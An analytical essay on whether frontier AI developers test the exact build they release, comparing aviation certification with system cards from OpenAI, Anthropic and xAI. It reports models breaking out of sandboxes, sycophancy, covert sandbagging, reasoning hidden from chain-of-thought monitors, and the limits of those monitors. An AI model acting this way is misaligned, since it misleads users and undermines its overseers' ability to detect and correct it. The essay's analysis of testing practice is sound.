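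Aviation regulators have moved more slowly. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on systems that assist or work with pilots. It covers only models that stop learning before approval, so the model in service is the one the agency assessed. It also distinguishes the trained model from the converted version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and calls for checks on both because conversion can change the model's outputs. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. An aviation authority can inspect and identify a learned system like any other file, but a learning system would become a new build every time it learned something.

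In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so driverless car companies can approve frequent software updates without a federal agency signing off on each one. In 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo published guidelines for deciding whether a specific release candidate is ready, meaning that any remaining risk is reasonable. Managers decide after reviewing evidence that includes engineering work on system safety and cybersecurity, tests of how the software avoids collisions, predictions of how often it will crash, and its compliance with traffic rules.

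Waymo's approach suits learned behaviour better than a list of scenarios that must all pass, because a driving system will fail some fraction of a large enough set of simulated emergencies, and statistical criteria can allow for that. A good average may hide a new failure, so the company needs specific tests as well. The guidelines describe methods more than numerical limits, so an outsider can't use them to check whether a particular release should have gone ahead.

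### How much of this applies to large AI models?

The identity checks apply to large models with little change, because the models are files and the checks don't depend on knowing what is inside them. A developer can fix a baseline, control the library that holds the weights, compare digests before and after loading, and inspect the set-up before each test. Open problem reports are also easy to apply, since a developer can list its model's known failures, classify them and say what limits their effects.

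Carrying results over is another matter, because it depends on a chain that the FAA's staff can follow from the system's requirements through the design, the source code and the executable code to the tests and their results. In a large model, the chain breaks in the middle:

| Link | Certified program | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A written statement of each thing the software must do | A written policy for some kinds of behaviour, with nothing for most requests |
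| Code | Particular functions that carry out the requirement | Billions of weights that all contribute to many kinds of answer |
| Coverage | A list of the statements that no test has reached | Little information, since one prompt runs nearly all the code |
| Effect of a change | Analysis of which other functions use the changed one | Measurement after the fact, by running the tests |

The requirement to exercise every statement loses its purpose when applied to a neural network. In a conventional program, it reveals untested behaviour because different inputs lead to different parts of the code. The code that runs a neural network performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test question could exercise almost every statement and the developer would still learn almost nothing about the model.

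An aircraft maker may skip a test after a change only if it shows that the change doesn't affect the result, so a developer can't cite aviation as a precedent for keeping old results after more training.

Change impact analysis still works for the ordinary software around the model, such as a billing page, so an AI company could use it there and rerun all the tests whenever the weights or prompt change.

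Another objection to the comparison is that AI models, unlike new aircraft, have an enormous amount of experience in use. A popular model may hold more conversations in a week than a test team could arrange in years. Aviation accepts a product's service history as evidence, and for a model that stays the same, that history could be very good evidence, especially about rare failures. But it has to be relevant to the software under review. A week of trouble-free conversations with one set of weights is evidence about those weights, and the developer has to start collecting again after the next round of training.

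## Which version do frontier AI developers test before release?

A system card, the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a large AI model, is the closest equivalent to an aircraft program's accomplishment summary. Some cards contain 200 pages of test results, and using those results in a release gate requires knowing which version of the model produced each one. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, throughout training, and they often test one while still training the next. A near-final checkpoint is one that the developer tests before release and then trains a little further, so it differs slightly from the model that users get.

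### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) reported results from both the release version and a near-final checkpoint. The company ran its own safety tests on the release version, checking, for example, whether it refuses harmful requests and how often it makes things up. The external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, used the near-final checkpoint, as did the evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks.

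Under that framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical and could deploy a model only if its rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI therefore based its decision to release o1 on tests of a checkpoint that it didn't release.

OpenAI accepted the earlier results on the basis of a short change impact analysis. It concluded that they still applied because the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formatting requests, and the base model was the same. OpenAI named the change, as an aviation engineer would have to, but its note on the scope of testing gives no measurements to show that the change had little effect.

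Better instruction following could easily affect the results of dangerous capability tests, because many of them require a model to use unfamiliar tools in a set format. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, estimated that in its tests of o1, about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. A version that followed instructions better would probably have made fewer of these mistakes and scored higher.

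Better instruction following can also affect safety. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an audit in which the system prompt encourages misuse. Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the greater vulnerability to better instruction following. These models presumably differ much more than two late checkpoints of o1 do, so the audit doesn't show that o1 became less safe in its last weeks. Still, it suggests that developers have a weak reason to skip a test if they do so because a new checkpoint only follows instructions better.

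One figure in the o1 card comes from a third version, o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI used an AI monitor to look for deception in o1-preview's written reasoning, and reported that the monitor had flagged 0.17% of what the card calls "o1's responses".

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI added the note about the two checkpoints on December 19, two weeks after the release. Until then, readers had to guess which checkpoint each result came from. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes writing a full draft about the results before learning that many of them belonged to another checkpoint. He had been puzzled that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results belonged to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

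An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had already replied to similar complaints on social media. Roon said the Preparedness evaluations had run on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". According to Roon, OpenAI hadn't updated the results because progress was so rapid that it had to write more system cards, and because the evaluations were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, so they didn't need to show the model at its best.

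Rapid progress is a good reason to start testing before training ends, since a company that waited for the final checkpoint would often be testing a model it was about to replace. But rapid progress is not evidence that the final checkpoint would have got the same results as the earlier one.

Roon's other reason works against OpenAI. To certify that a model isn't dangerous, the company needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but testing a weaker checkpoint gives a lower bound. OpenAI already described its Preparedness results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability, and using a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. Mowshowitz thought o1's ratings were probably right, apart from a possible "medium" in another category or two, but worried that the same combination of mistakes could cause a company to rate a high-risk model as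 medium.

The missing labels also led Mowshowitz to excuse weaknesses in o1. On a set of hard harmful requests, o1 avoided an unsafe answer 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, o1 helped 94% of the time, compared with 97.6% for o1-preview. Mowshowitz attributed the lack of progress to OpenAI testing the wrong checkpoint. According to a note it added later, OpenAI ran these tests on the release version, so the slightly lower scores applied to the product people were using.

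The release version was already out of date when the note appeared, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17 that the card doesn't cover.

### o3-mini, eight weeks later

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on January 31, 2025. This time the system card included the note on checkpoints from the start, and OpenAI carried over far fewer results from an earlier checkpoint (OpenAI, 2025). It used the near-final checkpoint only for the external red teaming and two tests of persuasion on human participants. It ran all the other tests, including the rest of the Preparedness evaluations, on the launched model.

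The results that OpenAI still carried over all came from tests that relied on people, and such tests take time to organize. For example, the security company Gray Swan opened the near-final checkpoint to public attack on January 4, nearly four weeks before launch. Attackers succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, about as often as against o1-mini (3.7%) but more often than against o1 (1.9%).

The pace of progress was a poor excuse for most of what happened with o1, because within two months OpenAI was running its automated tests on the version it launched. It is a much better excuse for not repeating red teaming on every version, because a developer can't ask hundreds of people to spend another month attacking a model after each small adjustment.

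A developer can save attacks that worked in earlier testing and replay them against the final checkpoint. This wouldn't find new weaknesses, but it would detect old ones that had come back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar practice, using regression tests to check that the model, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

### What more recent cards report

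xAI's practice has changed in the same direction as OpenAI's. For Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of its main model, the company ran every evaluation on a near-final checkpoint, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). It didn't describe the later changes or argue that the results still applied. For Grok 4.20, seven months later, it reported results for the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated.

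Evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, similarly use the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. The company also tests a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of their system card and those of earlier cards.

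OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini cards each have a section on the scope of testing after their account of the training. The GPT-6 Astra card has no such section there and instead describes the conditions of each test, mainly which safeguards were switched on.

| Developer | Version behind the company's own results | Version that outside testers had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1: the release version for safety tests, a near-final one for Preparedness tests. o3-mini: the launched version, except for two persuasion tests. GPT-6 Astra: conditions given test by test, often without the safeguards that users meet | o1 and o3-mini: near-final. GPT-6 Astra: a checkpoint with safeguards, in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions |
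| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: final snapshots unless specified | 5.1: different iterations, with and without safety training. 5.2: an early version, in METR's case |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast: near-final. Grok 4.20: the final deployed version unless stated | Grok 4.20: an early snapshot |

Stating that results are for the final version unless otherwise noted is much better than saying nothing, but readers still have to search a long document for the exceptions. A column in each results table giving the tested checkpoint's digest would be easier to use and harder to get wrong.

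### When an earlier or different version is the better one to test

The right-hand column of the table suggests that the most independent results tend to come from versions that users never get. This is understandable, because outside testers need weeks and a developer can't always hold a finished model that long. How much the mismatch matters depends on the kind of test.

Some tests measure what a model could do if misused. The released model is often a poor choice for these tests because it may refuse the task and score zero, which hides its ability. A helpful-only version gives a better estimate of the model's maximum ability. For example, Anthropic had a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 run simulated influence campaigns, and it scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets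 were simulated people.

Testing a checkpoint stronger than the release also gives a conservative estimate of the release's risk. Mowshowitz reports that METR tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. If METR had found that version safe enough on AI research, the finding would have applied to the weaker release with a safety margin. The released o1 was stronger than the version tested, so its results had no such margin.

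Other tests measure what the model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, and results from one version can't safely be applied to another. Anthropic placed successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The three versions came out within five months. A developer that reused the Mythos 5.1 figure for Mythos 5.2 would have overstated the rate by about seven times, and the next version could be worse instead of better.

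Outsiders also find behaviour that the company's own tests miss. During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. After a finding like this, it would make sense to give the same partner a day with the final checkpoint to repeat that scenario.

### Same weights, different product

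Even testing the final checkpoint may not test the product, because two products can have the same weights but different filters and tools. Builds B and C in the shop's example differed in this way, and Anthropic sells two products that differ similarly.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for access. The safeguards include classifiers that block high-risk requests. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology, so a Fable customer may receive answers from three different models.

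The classifiers also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but they let through a different set of requests, so the old blocking tests don't apply to the new version.

For its 5.1 card, Anthropic used Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what ordinary users experience. This is sensible as long as the labels are right, but some were wrong in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days after publication, the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable had done best on a test of running a simulated business, from "max" to "high". The mistakes were small, but they were about which build a result belonged to, and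 they were made by the people who had run the tests.

OpenAI often deliberately tests a model without its safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran its main tests of harmful requests without the system-level protections, to make sure the model's own behaviour was good enough. It did the same when testing resistance to jailbreaks and respect for restrictions. In one of these tests, Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error and looked for a way around it in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that many of its control measures would plausibly have stopped this behaviour, so users should see it less often than in the test.

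Testing one layer alone is useful because a good filter can mask a model's weaknesses until someone gets past it. But it can also misrepresent the product. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces with many opportunities for accidents, such as sending money or private data without permission. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

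| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Luna looks slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it. The policy cut the accident rate by more than half for the three older models but hardly changed it for Astra, whose rate was already low. Astra's unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its leaks of private data went from 4.3% to 4.5%. That increase is probably noise, but nobody could have predicted the combined result from the model and the policy separately. A release gate's critical test for data leaks therefore has to run on the assembled product.

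xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast shows how much a few lines of text can matter. On a test of whether a model states things it doesn't believe when under pressure to lie, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest responses 47% of the time. When xAI added instructions to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the rate fell to 21%. In one place xAI wrote that it had adopted this measure, and in another that the deployed system prompt contained no such instruction. A reader who wants to know how honest the product was has to work out which statement is correct.

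### Is a Pro version a different build?

Some products use the same weights and safeguards as another product but spend more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's Pro models do this by working on a problem along several parallel lines. In 2024, Mowshowitz complained that the o1 card covered neither the released o1 nor o1 pro. In 2026, critics objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without evaluating it separately.

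OpenAI considers the base model's results strong proxies for the Pro version's because the underlying model is the same. For the next Pro model, GPT-5.5 Pro, it ran separate evaluations in certain cases where the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

OpenAI's argument is quite good for tests of the model's inclinations, because a model that refuses to help with a crime in one line of reasoning will probably refuse in the others. The argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard step in a cyberattack 20% of the time, and the Pro version makes eight independent attempts and can recognize one that works. The Pro version then succeeds 1 − 0.8^8 of the time, or about 83%. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts are not fully independent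 and a model can't always tell which of its answers is right. Still, a developer with a 50% threshold would want to measure the Pro version's success rate.

Results for Grok 4.20 provide a partial check on how good such proxies are. xAI deploys it in two modes, with one agent or with several, and reported both for some tests. Users' jailbreaks succeeded 1% of the time with one agent and 2% with several. On a measure of overconfidence, where 0 is perfect, the single agent scored 0.19 and the multi-agent mode 0.26. These differences are modest, and the multi-agent mode did slightly better on one test of flattery. But xAI tested dangerous capabilities, where extra agents would be most likely to make a difference, only in single-agent mode.

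It seems reasonable to rely on the base model's results for tests in which extra computing power can't plausibly help, and to rerun the capability tests on the Pro version. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.5 Pro is close to this, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgment of which cases are material. The gate should therefore fix the list of tests to repeat before anyone sees the base model's results.

### The name stays and the model changes

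Even when a developer tests exactly the version it releases, the results can be out of date within weeks. In the o1 and o3-mini system cards, which came out eight weeks apart, OpenAI used the same tests of whether a model obeys its highest-ranking instructions and included the older GPT-4o for comparison. In the tutoring tests below, the model must not give away the answer to a problem while a user tries to trick it. In the other tests, it must not reveal a phrase or password.

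| Test, and where the instruction was | GPT-4o in the o1 card | GPT-4o in the o3-mini card |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, system message | 33% | 62% |
| Tutoring, developer message | 58% | 67% |
| Phrase, user message | 74% | 87% |
| Phrase, developer message | 82% | 73% |
| Password, developer message | 69% | 66% |

Between the two cards, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to rank instructions by their source. Of the nine scores for this skill, six rose, one stayed the same and two fell. If the shop had rented GPT-4o in December and tested whether it could keep a phrase secret, the result would have been out of date by the end of January, even though the model's name had not changed.

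In both the o3-mini and the GPT-6 Astra system cards, OpenAI warns that the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched. Using later versions is fair to readers choosing a model today, but it means that a system card records a model at one date, and that figures under the same model name in two cards may belong to different builds.

A product can also change while its underlying model stays the same. On September 29, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Passing tests in a chat window is weak evidence about an agent that works unattended for days, so OpenAI was right to cover the new product separately.

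### A misconfigured test

A test run on the right checkpoint can still give a wrong result if it is misconfigured. On September 22, 19 days after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well a model answers health questions, and explained that the earlier evaluations had been misconfigured. Neither the change log nor the note above the table gives the old scores or describes the error, so a reader can't tell how far off the scores were.

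The corrected scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' questions | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. A change in the answer length, the effort setting or the penalty would change the score even if the model stayed the same.

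In a release gate, a misconfigured run should get the verdict "error", whatever its score, and the gate should stay shut until the team repeats the run. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction under a dated heading. The correction would have been more useful with the old figures beside the new ones, because readers could then have judged whether anyone had relied on a materially wrong result. Inspecting the set-up before each test, as aviation does, takes little effort and can catch this kind of mistake.

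### What the law asks for

Anthropic has a compliance framework for the rules it has to meet, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, it gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, some with safety training and some without, and uses their findings when deciding whether to launch the model.

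The California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law lets developers decide how much change is substantial, and it doesn't require them to run the tests behind a summary on the exact version they deploy.

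Developers sign the voluntary EU code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting the model on the market. It must update the report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. This is close to aviation's change impact analysis, since the developer may keep its old results until a change undermines them.

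Both rules target large changes. The last round of training on o1 made the model better at following instructions. OpenAI described this as an incremental improvement, and few lawyers would call it a substantial modification. A developer could probably comply with either rule and still release a checkpoint that its outside testers had never seen.

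## Does a failed test stop a frontier model's release?

The California law and the EU code let developers set most of their own limits, so the effect of a bad result depends mainly on the companies' own policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy on catastrophic risks. Many of the tests in these policies measure dangerous abilities, so the worrying result is a high score. For example, a model that does very well on questions about growing viruses might help somebody make a weapon. After a score like that, all three policies usually require the developer to add safeguards, and it may then release the model.

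### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI development. It addresses very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

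A release decision goes roughly like this:

1. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign of danger.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has reached High or Critical. It may ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has, OpenAI compiles a report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work.
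4. The group recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

Only the first step has fixed numbers. At the second, the group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a model can exceed an indicative threshold without officially reaching High. The group also can't block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and may decide without it.

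At step 4 the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't quantify that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

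The only outright prohibition applies when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has moved away from fixed rules. Its second version required a set of safeguards for each capability threshold, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the company had met them. The third version, from early 2026, relies more on regular Risk Reports and no longer contains an unconditional promise to hold a model back until those safeguards are ready. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, if Anthropic releases a model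 "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis.

That discussion can leave a lot to judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to causes other than AI doing the research and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

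The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The model cannot be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate.

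| Policy | What holds up a release | Who decides | Fixed or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability without sufficient safeguards | The chief executive or a designee, advised by an internal group | Fixed warning scores, then judgement |
| Anthropic | In version 2, a crossed threshold without the required safeguards. In version 3, mainly the company's own assessment of the risk | In version 2, the chief executive and a designated officer | Mostly judgement |
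| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | A corporate governance body | Fixed alerts, then judgement |

None of these requires every critical test to pass on one build. They most resemble aviation's treatment of open problem reports, where a company may leave a serious fault unfixed if it can show that something else makes the effect acceptable.

### GPT-4o and the test nobody had written

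Most faults in AI products are far too small for these policies to cover. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

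OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who got it in trials against the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tested for it. It chose the good results over the testers' vague warning and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

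The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI suspected that these changes, though each had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or people's impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

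A pass-all gate would have let this update through because none of the listed tests failed. The only warning was the testers' unease, which OpenAI weighed less heavily than the quantitative results. Its promise to treat such concerns as blocking addresses that directly, but when a concern has no pass condition, someone must still be willing to insist on it the day before a launch.

### Tests that come before internal use

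An AI agent can do damage before its release, because the developer tests it and its staff use it first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that during testing their models had inadvertently breached the systems of several institutions, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers therefore need a gate before employees start using a model.

Anthropic set up a gate for the internal release of Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version for widespread use. The model passed, and staff got it on February 24, 2026, though 24 hours is very little time to find rare behaviour. Anthropic still reported a few problematic actions by early internal versions, as well as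 problems in its own safety processes that it found after using the model internally.

The company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the measures OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also restricted Astra's internal use for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, and monitored all its work with tools. Monitors could page a person, who could stop the work. These are gates in the sense that a bad result keeps the model from its next users. OpenAI's account is short and gives no pass conditions, so outsiders can't judge how hard the gate is to pass.

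### Worse results that didn't stop a release

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most safety tests, but worse on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. These monitors are much less useful if the model can leave things out of that reasoning.

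OpenAI told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In another experiment, researchers told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming. This is a serious problem for a release gate because dangerous-capability tests depend on the model trying.

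OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the bad results came from experiments in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Other evidence was also reassuring. Astra couldn't hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, and monitors that also saw its actions did much better, though it sometimes evaded those too.

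The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the alignment evidence depends on monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so part of the drop could come from Astra writing less down. Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. The drop was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned this, but that check can't cover suspicions that a model did not express. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified far fewer data labels than Sol, but thought that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

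OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations, but it didn't publish the limit with the card.

#### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, in September 2026 despite a smaller regression. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, though less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Its relative weaknesses were cooperating with misuse and believing users who claimed an authorization it couldn't check. Anthropic reasoned that the conclusions of its August Risk Report still held because the model was an incremental update to Mythos 5 with no new kinds of ability. It acknowledged having less evidence for two of the report's claims, because staff had used the new model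 for less time.

The result of any rule against regressions depends on which baseline somebody chooses. Mythos 5.1 passes when compared with Mythos 5 but fails when compared with Opus 5. An overall score can also hide a larger change in part of what it measures. In multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 responded safely 73% of the time through the developer interface, down from 94% for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own app, the rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

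The inconclusive influence-campaign result from the previous section is harder to defend. To reach Anthropic's upper tier, a model must run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and must also build trust with its targets and change their beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic hadn't tested the last part on real people, so it left open whether the model reached that tier.

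Under a pass-all gate, the developer would instead have to run a better test or act as if the model had reached the tier. In the same release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was close to its upper tier for cyberattacks but had not reached it, and deployed safeguards as if it had.

#### Astra's biology tests

OpenAI also takes the cautious reading in biology. It has four tests for the High threshold, and it counts a refusal as a correct answer, since a refusal might hide knowledge:

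| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the warning score on two tests without the adjustment and on three with it. OpenAI treated the model as High, though it thought two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative. High safeguards were already in place for earlier models, so the decision didn't delay the release.

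### Releases that developers delayed or withheld

The clearest delay at OpenAI came from a cybersecurity rating. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, but hopefully not too long (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

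By the September 3 release, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach Critical, although the evidence was mixed. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of the hardest type, which use real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official version in another 12. It exploited the hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

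OpenAI then released the model with its strongest safeguards so far. Two days before the launch, Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The version for ordinary users almost always refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of such requests, compared with 92% for approved defenders. Companies have to switch Astra on before their staff can use it, and the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

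The most dangerous rating in OpenAI's framework delayed a release by weeks and changed what the public received. It isn't clear that OpenAI followed the framework exactly. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating. In its August announcement, OpenAI described new controls and a partial pause, with development continuing under the controls, but didn't say whether the controls amounted to the Critical standard. If OpenAI had already specified that standard internally, the partial pause was consistent with the rule, but outsiders couldn't tell.

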